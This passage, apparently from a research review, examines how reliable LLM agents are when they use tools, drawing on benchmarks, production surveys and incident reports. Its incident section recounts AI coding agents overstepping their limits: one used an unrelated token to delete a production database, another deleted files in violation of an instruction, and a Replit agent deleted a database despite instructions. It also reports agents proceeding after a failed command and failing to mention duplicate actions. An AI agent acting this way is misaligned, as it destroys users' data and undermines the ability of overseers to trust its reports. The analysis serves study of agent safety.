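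In a harder version, the researchers replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which made occasional arithmetic mistakes. They ran each operation three times and took the majority answer, and the agent could still produce correct digests. A long chain can therefore include unreliable tools if repeating a call does no harm and the errors differ between attempts. The shop's tools don't meet these conditions. Repeating a refund call could refund the customer more than once, and an out-of-date payment record may give the same wrong answer each time.

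### Telling length from difficulty

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in. A harness can summarise a long task into a short input, and a task with few steps can include a huge document. An agent that fails after 50 calls may therefore have trouble with the number of decisions or only with the accumulated text.

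A low score on multi-step tasks doesn't show that errors compounded. *Less Is More* suggests that compounding explains why its Qwen2.5-72B agent got 25.0% of results right, while the same model got 58.3% when it only filled in a form and ordinary code wrote the database query. But the code behind the form covered every task in the benchmark, while the agent had to work out for itself how to use five tools. The grading also compared the agent's written answer with raw query output, and a more lenient comparison raised its score to 35.0%. Even on tasks that a single query could answer, where errors have little chance to compound, the agent scored 38.1% and the form-filling version scored 57.1%.

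Comparing long runs with short ones, rather than long tasks with short ones, can also mislead because failure can make a run longer. In AgentProcessBench, failed runs on GAIA averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. Failed runs were also longer on HotpotQA and τ²-Bench, but shorter on BFCL, where the rules end a round as soon as the agent stops calling tools. On GAIA, success would therefore decline with the number of calls the agent actually made, even if every task needed the same number of calls.

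Some long runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's errors. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Longer runs send more requests, so they have more chances to trigger such a filter, but this is a different problem from a wrong value passing from one call to the next.

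The best evidence that length itself reduces accuracy comes from experiments that repeat the same simple step. In the running-sum task, turn 100 was no harder than turn 1, yet the models were less accurate at turn 100, even when the history contained no errors. Reasoning models got much further on this task, so the effect may not be as strong in current agents. Even if every step is equally reliable, the product rule predicts more failures on longer tasks. ToolBench-X, HORIZON and *Less Is More* don't separate either effect from that of harder steps, which longer tasks may contain.

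A developer can check this for a particular agent. In the shop, the agent issues the refund after four lookups. The developer can run some tests from the beginning and start others at the refund, with a short summary of the correct lookup results. If the agent gets the refund wrong equally often in both, the refund step is hard and a shorter chain won't help. If it does worse in the full runs, the developer can look only at the full runs in which every lookup was correct. If refund errors are still more common there than in the short runs, that suggests the longer history is causing them. If not, the extra errors must have come from the lookups.

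## Tests on live services and surveys of production use

In most experiments described so far, the researchers built the tools and chose how they would fail. Several benchmarks instead connect agents to real MCP servers, which give access to services such as GitHub and Google Maps. These tests are more realistic, but both the service and the right answer may change between runs.

### Checking answers that change

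*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 231 tasks, such as planning a route or analysing share prices, that use 11 servers. Some correct answers change over time, such as the price of a flight next month, so the grading programs look up the current answer when they grade a run. Hasan and colleagues later used the same tasks to test tool descriptions they had rewritten.

Many agents also have to change data. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 127 tasks for the note-taking service Notion, GitHub, a PostgreSQL database, a file system and a web browser. After each run, a script checks whether the pages, files or records are in the right state, and the test program then resets them.

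*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that experts wrote for 36 servers, and nearly all the questions require at least two servers. Each question has a list of facts, 4.7 on average, that a correct answer should contain. A model judges which of these facts the agent's answer includes, and the answer passes if it includes at least 75% of them. An answer with three facts right and one wrong can therefore pass, which would be too lenient for a shop if the wrong fact were the amount of a refund.

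For *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had agents solve tasks on 121 live servers and recorded every result. They then tested 24 models on 750 of these tasks, using the recordings in place of the servers. A program checked whether each run produced the necessary effects, such as a call to a suitable tool, and ignored the final answer.

| Benchmark | Date of scores | Best model | Success |
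|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 43.72% |
| MCPMark | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 52.56% |
| MCP-Atlas | 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | 82.2% |
| DynamicMCPBench | July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 51.2% (all three runs) |

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, especially the two from 2025. The scores are also low partly because Luo and colleagues removed any task that a model could solve consistently within five tries, and Wu and colleagues made their tasks harder over several rounds. The scores are therefore poor estimates of how often agents fail at ordinary work.

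### How many failures involve tool use

Bandi and colleagues used an automated diagnosis to assign one main cause to each of about 6,900 failed runs by 20 models. Tool use accounted for 36.7% of the failures. The agent called no tool in 10.5% of all failures, failed to recover from an error in 10.3%, chose the wrong tool in 9.0%, and passed malformed arguments in 6.9%. The other 63.3% were what the paper calls cognitive failures, such as stopping too early (18.7%), misunderstanding the task (15.1%), or combining the results wrongly (12.0%).

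Better models make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 59.8% of the tasks, and 46.7% of those failures involved tool use, so about 28% of all tasks ended in a failure involving tool use. The same calculation gives about 5% for Muse Spark.

These categories describe what the agent did, and none of them covers tool faults. If a search returned only half the matching records without reporting an error, the failure would probably be attributed to the agent combining its results wrongly. Better tools or descriptions could therefore prevent some failures outside the 36.7%. That figure also includes runs in which the agent never tried a tool, and a more reliable service would not have helped in those runs.

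In MCPMark, over half of the failed runs for most models ended normally but left the wrong final state. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the share was over 80%. A harness that checked only for crashes and error messages would have missed these failures.

Some failures come from undocumented rules, such as the date rule in the stock-price tool that Hasan and colleagues examined. In MCP-Universe, models often requested a share price from the Yahoo Finance server using the same start and end date, which the tool does not accept. When Luo and colleagues let the models try out the tools before starting the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved three more of the 39 browser tasks but no more of the finance tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on the browser tasks.

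Real agents may also have many more tools than they need. When Luo and colleagues connected Claude Sonnet 4 to seven servers with 94 tools, its success on map tasks fell from 22.22% (ten tasks) to 11.11% (five tasks). In DynamicMCPBench, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points when the agent had to find the right tools in a catalogue of 1,168.

### What live services add and what they cost

Bandi and colleagues report that their live servers produced rate limits, results split over several pages, mismatched schema versions and temporary errors, all of which simulated tools often leave out. Tests on live services check authentication less thoroughly, because researchers usually set up the accounts and access keys beforehand, so an agent is less likely to encounter an expired login than it would be in production.

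Wu and colleagues found that models generally did better with local services than with remote ones. GPT-5 succeeded in 76.19% of runs on the local PostgreSQL tasks and 41.96% on the remote Notion tasks, although it did slightly worse with the local browser (43.00%) than with GitHub (47.83%), which is remote. The researchers suggest that models have seen less training data from remote services, which restrict access. The tasks also differ between services, which may explain some of the gap.

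Live services make results hard to repeat. Kamiński and colleagues reran 246 of their recorded solutions on the live servers, and 938 calls went through. Of these, 33% gave exactly the same result as before, 67% succeeded but returned something different, and 0.4% failed because a schema had changed or stored data had disappeared. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Even if all of those failures were permanent, at most 26% of calls would be broken.

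A result can change and still be correct, as a share price does. But if researchers test one model in March and another in May, part of the difference in their scores may come from changes in the data. How often results change also depends on the subject. Servers for software developers gave the same result 90% of the time, while those that search academic or government sources did so only 19% to 25% of the time.

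Recordings solve this problem, but in DynamicMCPBench an agent that makes a call unlike any in the recording gets an error, even if the call would have worked on the live server. Human reviewers of one model's results agreed with the automatic grader in 74% of cases. They agreed with about 95% of its passing grades, so most of its errors were runs it wrongly failed, and the scores are probably too low.

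Another solution is to avoid tools that change anything. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) left out servers that keep data from one query to the next, because tracking and resetting that data makes tests harder to reproduce. In DynamicMCPBench, only 12% of tasks change anything on a server. Apart from MCPMark, these benchmarks therefore mostly test how agents read data and offer little evidence about actions such as refunds.

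Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration tested. When a deployed agent's model, prompt or tools change, developers have to retest whatever the change affects.

### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first published in February 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

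| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time | Five runs of each task, compared by outcome, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Success with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal success |
| Predictability | Whether it can tell when it has failed | The agent's stated confidence after each task, compared with the outcome |
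| Safety | How much harm its failures do | A model's judgement of how often the agent broke a rule and how serious that was |

The outcome consistency score for each task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures only whether the outcome is the same each time. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the agent's confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent is 90% confident of success on a task and fails, its squared error for that task is 0.81.

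Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic error.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline requests because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers.

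Over these two years, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models had more realistic confidence and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes were only slightly more consistent. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The slow rise is partly due to how the scores are defined. If a model goes from always failing a task to succeeding three times in five, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04. The paper reports that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggests this is because large models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that small models fail the same tasks every time. Robustness can also stay flat as a model improves,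 because it is the ratio of the success rate with faults to the normal success rate. If a model's success rate doubles from 40% to 80% normally and from 36% to 72% with faults, its robustness score stays at 0.9.

Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. An agent that succeeded or failed with equal probability would score 0.2 on average, not 0. Five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest possible score is 0.04, and more than a third of the time this agent's runs would split four to one or five to none. The researchers add that they minimized the models' randomness where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than the ones tested.

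Most models scored close to the maximum on tool faults, although each fault had a 20% chance of occurring. Faults lowered success by 35 to 50 points in ToolBench-X, but that benchmark usually allowed only one retry per failed tool, and some of its faults gave no error message. Changed data formats also did little harm in the newer study, but rewording the user's request considerably lowered some models' success. A shop that tests its agent with only one wording of each request could miss this weakness.

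### Failing the same task or a different one each time

Each model attempted all 127 MCPMark tasks four times, so it is possible to separate the tasks a model always fails from those it fails only sometimes.

| Model | Average success | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.56% | 43 | 44 | 40 |
| Grok-4 | 31.69% | 23 | 34 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.15% | 16 | 41 | 70 |
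| GPT-5 mini | 27.36% | 12 | 46 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 24.80% | 16 | 36 | 75 |

GPT-5 solved 43 tasks in every run and failed 40 in every run. On the other 44, the outcome changed from run to run. If it had the same 52.56% chance of success on every task, it would solve about ten every time and fail about six every time. Much of its failure is therefore concentrated in particular tasks.

If an agent fails every time, the cause is probably something all the runs share, such as a tool description that it always misreads. If it fails only now and then, the cause is likely something that varies, such as the model's choices or an unstable service. In the shop, if all five of five partial refunds were in the wrong unit, that would suggest a problem with the description of `issue_refund`, while one wrong refund out of five would look more like chance.

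This is only a clue. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row in 41% of cases, so some of the tasks that were never solved may simply be hard. A task can also be faulty, as nearly half of τ-bench's airline requests were. In DynamicMCPBench, the recorded solutions to 104 of the 750 tasks failed the benchmark's own check when the researchers regraded them. These tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model.

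A developer can test the explanation by rewriting the suspect description and repeating the runs. If the results don't change, the next things to check are the tool itself and the expected answer.

More recent models also seem to fail mostly on the same tasks from one attempt to the next. In DynamicMCPBench, the strongest models' success rate on single attempts was only 7 to 8 percentage points higher than their rate of succeeding in all three attempts. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in all three on 51.2% of tasks, whereas a model with a 59% chance of success on every task would do so on only 21%. The recordings exaggerate this pattern somewhat because they remove any variation in the tools.

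### How teams use agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or in a pilot. Among the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

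The teams they interviewed also limit what the tools can do:

- One team's agent investigates outages and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the live system. It also works through simplified APIs that hide the details of that system.
- Agents with write access work in a sandbox, and their changes have to pass automatic checks before they reach the live system.
- Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it.
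- In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent works within it.

Many teams release an agent to their own employees first, since mistakes there do less harm and an expert is close by. Some customer-facing agents need a person's approval for critical steps.

Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In the interviews, teams reported too few test cases, more errors on complex tasks, and trouble connecting agents to older systems. Feedback can also be slow, since a team may not notice an AI insurance agent's mistake until a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke their prompts and workflows.

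Most teams rely on people to find errors. In the survey, 74% of respondents had people check the agent's output, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks. A reviewer can catch a badly worded email, but can't tell whether a refund has been paid if they see only the same "Refund accepted" message as the agent.

Later reports describe similar limits. *Agentic AI in Industry*, published in May 2026, studied 12 companies. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, 11 of them used agents in production only at the first or second level, and one reached the third. At the second level, agents did bounded jobs such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and people or tests checked the results before anyone relied on them. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica reported in November 2026 that agents at the electricity company Duke Energy coordinate grid-planning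 simulations, while engineers review the results and make the decisions.

Other companies plan to skip this review for some tasks. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automatic tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop over one month may be due as much to differences in who answered as to any change of mind.

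Automatic approval depends on good tests, which many organisations lack. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an October survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, while 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output.

### Who answers these surveys

Pan and colleagues found their respondents through professional contacts, online groups and events for people who build agents. They could interview a company's staff only if the company allowed it. The respondents probably know more about agents than the average team and may have more success with them.

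Surveys by software companies have a different bias. Dynatrace, which sells tools for monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders and found that 50% of their organisations had some agents in production. Senior leaders are less likely than engineers to know how often a particular tool times out. Lorica also warns that most published results from deployments come from vendors or the companies using the agents.

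Pan and colleagues restricted their main analysis to systems in production or in a pilot, which excludes most failed projects. For example, a team that had abandoned its agent after a series of wrong refunds would not appear in it. This makes it hard to tell whether short runs and restricted tools are the reason the included projects survived, because abandoned projects may have used the same precautions.

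## Reported incidents in deployed systems

The surveys in the previous section mostly covered agents that worked well enough to stay in use. Accident reports cover some of the failures, often in enough detail to reconstruct the calls. In each of the four cases below, an agent destroyed data and a tool's behaviour contributed to the loss. Several of the agents apologised afterwards and explained what they had done. These explanations are weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of why it made a call can be plausible but wrong.

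### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway stored the data.

Later accounts mix up the companies involved. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, has Anthropic operating Cursor, for example. The best sources are the founder of PocketOS, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and a member of Railway's staff, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane blamed Railway and had contacted lawyers, so the two sides had little reason to agree, but both published the same command. Their accounts give this sequence:

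1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. From the command line, it sent Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a storage volume. The volume held the production database.
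4. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, since the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that doesn't indicate the environment, but we can't confirm the guess from the command alone.

A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API offered no way to undo a deletion. The API call also made the backups disappear from the dashboard, so Crane believed they were gone. Railway has since added the 48-hour recovery period to the API.

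The two accounts disagree about permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because the limited tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, don't restrict the type of action. A token for managing domains in production might therefore have been able to delete the production volume.

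Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database (two days after the deletion, according to Mallett), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption. Many retellings, however, rely on Crane's post, which predates the recovery.

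It is less clear whether the agent disobeyed an instruction. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and Crane says the agent's rules forbade destructive actions. But the rule the agent quoted covers destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history. A request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording.

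### A folder that did not exist

*Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database concerns Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported asking it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to an account archived by the database, the agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in and suggested moving the files to a new folder. The `mkdir` command it ran to create that folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files. Attempts to restore them failed.

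Moving files can destroy them because some move commands also rename. If the agent moves `notes.txt` to `project` and no folder of that name exists, the command may rename the file to `project`. Each file moved after that gets the same name and replaces the one before it, until only the last remains. This would explain why a single file survived.

The agent instead said that the files had gone to "an unknown location". A reader in the forum thread *Another AI fail* objected that moving files to a missing folder produces an error and doesn't delete anything. That is true of only some forms of the command. With others, wrongly assuming that the folder exists can destroy files.

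The agent also guessed afterwards that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". If the command did return an error message, the agent overlooked it. Either way, listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the problem. Permissions contributed little to the incident, since the agent needed access to these files to do what Gupta had asked.

In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex agent describes another way for a file command to go wrong. The agent tried to delete a small temporary folder, and the whole workspace disappeared. The command passed through two command-line programs before reaching the one that deletes folders, and the user suspects that the folder's name was dropped before it reached that last program. The evidence is circumstantial, since it rests on the command running for about 14 seconds before timing out,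 which would be a long time for a small folder. If the user is right, the incident is a real-world counterpart to the invocation errors in ToolBench-X, where software between the agent and the tool drops part of a valid request.

### A production database used as a scratch copy

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website within ten minutes. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to read the code, run commands and fix database problems on its own, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab.

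The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure and records them in files called migrations. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure. For this, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a disposable database that it empties before replaying the migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url`, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated set of migrations.

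The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users, reviews and about 130 entries on software tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys vanished because the old migrations didn't contain them. The developer could restore much of the data from backups and other copies, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

Antipov concludes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The agent may instead have known which database it was using but not known that Prisma empties the shadow database. The command fits both explanations. A clearer label on the database would help prevent the first mistake, and a clearer description of the argument would help prevent the second.

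Prisma worked as designed, but a command called `diff` sounds read-only, and whether it destroys anything depends on one argument. MCP's hints would not capture this well, because each hint applies to a whole tool. If a server's author marked the tool as destructive, the harness would also warn the user about harmless comparisons.

### The 48,000 deleted files

A developer working on software for analysing stock options reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to make repairs on copies of the files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well, but the last, rebuilding a test copy of the project, did not.

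Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the agent found the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another location on the disk, in this case the live project. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

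The deletion also removed files from the folder where git keeps the project's history. The index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The reports mention no recovery of the lost files.

The agent probably had the same disk access as the developer. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov notes from the product's documentation that the built-in version needs an additional Linux layer on Windows. The job required permission to delete the mirror, not the live project.

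The agent broke the instruction to leave the originals alone, apparently without realising it, so repeating the instruction or making it more emphatic would have made little difference. The agent could have avoided the error by checking where each folder really led before deleting anything.

This is the weakest of the four cases as evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* cites a Reddit post that is no longer visible, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of deleted files. Several other outlets covered the story, but InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both cite TechRadar, so the additional coverage is not independent evidence.

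### Four contributing causes

| Case | Unclear documentation | Unexpected tool behaviour | Excessive permission | Disregard of an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, on the page for creating tokens | Yes, the API deleted at once while the dashboard allowed an undo | Yes, the token covered the whole account | Partly, since nobody had asked for a deletion |
| Gemini CLI | Not shown | Yes, moving files to a missing folder overwrote them | No, the task required access to the files | None reported |
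| Website database | Not shown | Yes, a comparison emptied a database, though by design | Yes, the agent had full access to live data | None reported |
| 48,000 files | Not shown | Yes, junctions looked like ordinary folders | Yes, the agent could delete the originals | Broken, apparently by accident |

Each of these losses occurred when an agent misjudged what a command would affect. No service timed out or went down, and the commands that did the damage ran as their developers had built them. A schema check would have passed `volumeDelete`, for instance, because the request was valid.

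The role of documentation is harder to assess. The one clear gap was on Railway's token page, and it misled the person who created the token, not the agent. Crane says Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but considers the warning buried. A warning doesn't help an agent that acts without reading it, so the improvements measured in the documentation experiments may not carry over to cases like these. In those experiments, the harness included the tool description in the model's context, whereas the agents in these incidents mostly worked through a command line, which gives access to thousands of commands without describing them.

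In most of these cases, removing any one of several causes would have prevented or reduced the loss. PocketOS, for example, could have undone the deletion if the API had delayed it by 48 hours, even with the same token and the same decision by the agent. Naming a single root cause, as many incident collections do, is therefore misleading.

Some accidents have little to do with the interface. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The account doesn't suggest that the tool misled the agent. Restricted access would have helped, but a better tool description probably would not have.

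In both cases where Claude was working on a developer's own project, it reported the damage without being asked. That compares well with the LIMBO experiment, where agents seldom mentioned their duplicate actions. But thousands of missing files are much easier to notice than a second email, and in the September case the script had already finished.

### How researchers and companies count incidents

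The most relevant count of accidental damage is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the security company Cyera. The research team gathered 7,246 public records, covering September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They filtered and grouped the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

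Cyera published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in July as part of a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. This commercial interest gives the company a reason to define damage broadly, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

The published categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344. One category includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers, but a robotaxi is a different kind of system from an LLM calling tools. Three incidents each involved a $47,000 bill for an agent stuck in a loop, so some may be retellings of the same story. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, which contradicts Railway's account.

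Deletion and destruction of code is the largest group of accidents, with 65 cases, compared with 23 in which an agent silently corrupted data or invented results. As with the issue trackers, part of this difference probably reflects what people notice, since a missing database is more obvious than a wrong monthly total.

Other collections give different results because they select incidents differently. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026) lists 199 incidents and attributes 82 of them (41%) to untrusted instructions, the cause of attacks that hide commands in the text an agent reads. Another 27 involve high-impact actions that would have required a confirmation or a limit in a human process. The list includes 30 incidents from companies' own test environments, which a count of accidents in deployed systems would exclude. One author read 30 randomly chosen incidents and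 agreed with the assigned cause every time, so the labels appear consistent, but this check can't correct for incidents missing from the collection.

*The Agent Incident Registry* contains 487 records, published in September. It separates incidents that caused harm from demonstrations, in which researchers prove that an attack could work but nobody suffers a loss. Because the records include both, counting all 487 as accidents would overstate the harm done so far.

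Selection also affects how severe the reported cases are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved data that the user could not fully recover, including 23% with a total loss. The share among all such accidents is probably lower, because developers who can quickly restore a file have little reason to report the accident. In 8% of the reports, the affected user was unaware of the problem; these reports came from security researchers.

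*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 16,586 GitHub issues, which three language models reduced to 789 candidates for people to review. Any issue that the models wrongly rejected is therefore missing from the results.

Trends over time are equally hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If twice as many people use agents, accidents can double while the risk per task stays the same, and press coverage of one deletion may encourage others to report theirs.

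A well-documented case can establish that a failure can happen in practice. The PocketOS accounts show that an agent can find a forgotten token and use it to delete a live database with one valid request. A developer whose system has the same features should take that risk seriously, even if nobody has reported a second case.

Like issue trackers, case reports can't establish how common such failures are. If coding agents had carried out 10 million tasks in the period Cyera studied, 65 destructive incidents would mean about one in 150,000 tasks. With a billion tasks, the rate would be about one in 15 million. The true number of incidents is also higher than 65 by an unknown amount. Estimating the rate would require logs from a defined group of agents, including all the tasks in which nothing went wrong.

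## Deployment measures and how well they work

A company that deploys an agent has to choose safeguards before it knows how often the agent's tools will fail. Besides the better descriptions, call checks and idempotency keys covered earlier, it can use a model trained on faulty tools, have several models vote on each step, prepare ways to undo mistakes, and limit what the agent may do without a person's approval. Researchers have tested training, voting and undo methods in controlled trials, but the evidence for limits and approval comes mostly from accident reports and general argument.

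### Training on simulated faults

Models usually learn to use tools from examples in which the tools work. Fault training adds timeouts, cut-off results or misleading descriptions to these examples so that models practise recovering from them.

Zhou and colleagues, who based the faults in AgentRobustBench on public issue trackers, tried this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. They trained one version on about 4,000 ordinary examples and another on a similar number with typing errors, duplicate tools or misleading labels, but no service errors. In the test, the model's first call always returned an error such as a timeout, after which it had another turn.

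| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Correct without faults | Correct after a service error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of ordinary examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training on ordinary examples made the model worse at recovering, and imitation almost eliminated recovery. Training on disturbed examples raised recovery above its original level, but the model still failed most of the time.

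The gain came largely from the model making a second call more often. It made no second call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the version trained on ordinary examples, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462. Retrying helps in this benchmark because repeating the right call always earns full credit, but retrying a refund that timed out could pay the customer twice.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes NoisyAgent, a training method that introduces faults gradually. Training starts with clear requests and working tools. Once the model's performance with faults is within five percentage points of its performance without them, the faults become more frequent and more severe, affecting up to half of the attempts. On retail tasks with faults, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 31.1% of runs before training, 37.7% after the same training without faults,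 and 43.2% after training with them. The figures for airline tasks were 31.5%, 39.0% and 46.0%. Training without faults therefore accounted for slightly more than half of each gain.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) combines training with a lookup. The agent is trained on more than 50,000 examples of tool use, with recoveries written by GPT-5. When it meets an error, a program finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies the recommended response. Gemma-3-12B recovered from 23.8% of failures with neither the training nor the lookup, 61.4% with the training alone, and 89.7% with both.

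These figures may not carry over to real services, because GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results. The model may have learned to produce recoveries that GPT-5 rates highly. The paper's recovery rates for errors unlike those in training match its main test rates to one decimal place, so they are doubtful evidence that the skill generalises.

A deployer that can't retrain its model can still give it advice while it works. In the Bench2Robust study, Chen and colleagues compared training with this kind of advice, using Qwen3-4B on retail tasks with frequent faults. Success rose from 20.1% to 26.4% with training alone, to 36.9% with advice and past recovery rates but no training, and to 40.8% with all three. Success on tasks without faults stayed at about 64%. The training didn't reward the agent for correctly abandoning an impossible task, because the researchers worried that such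 a reward would teach it to stop too early, but stopping to ask a person may be the right response to an unresolved refund.

### Voting among several models

If a model makes a random mistake, other models will probably not make the same one. The Six Sigma Agent, from Patel and colleagues at the company Lyzr, splits a task into small steps and has five models answer each step. A program groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it holds at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it adds voters, up to 13.

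Suppose there is an odd number $n$ of voters, each wrong with probability $p$ independently of the others, and let $m = (n+1)/2$ be the smallest majority. The chance that a majority is wrong is

$$P_n = \sum_{j=m}^{n} \frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\; p^{j}\,(1-p)^{n-j}$$

If 13 voters err independently, each with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance that a majority is wrong is about one in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps in three business applications. That is about one error every 294,000 steps, so confirming the figure would take a very large test.

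Their own analysis of correlated errors gives a much less favourable result. It assumes that with probability $\rho$ all the voters are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently:

$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_n + \rho\,p$$

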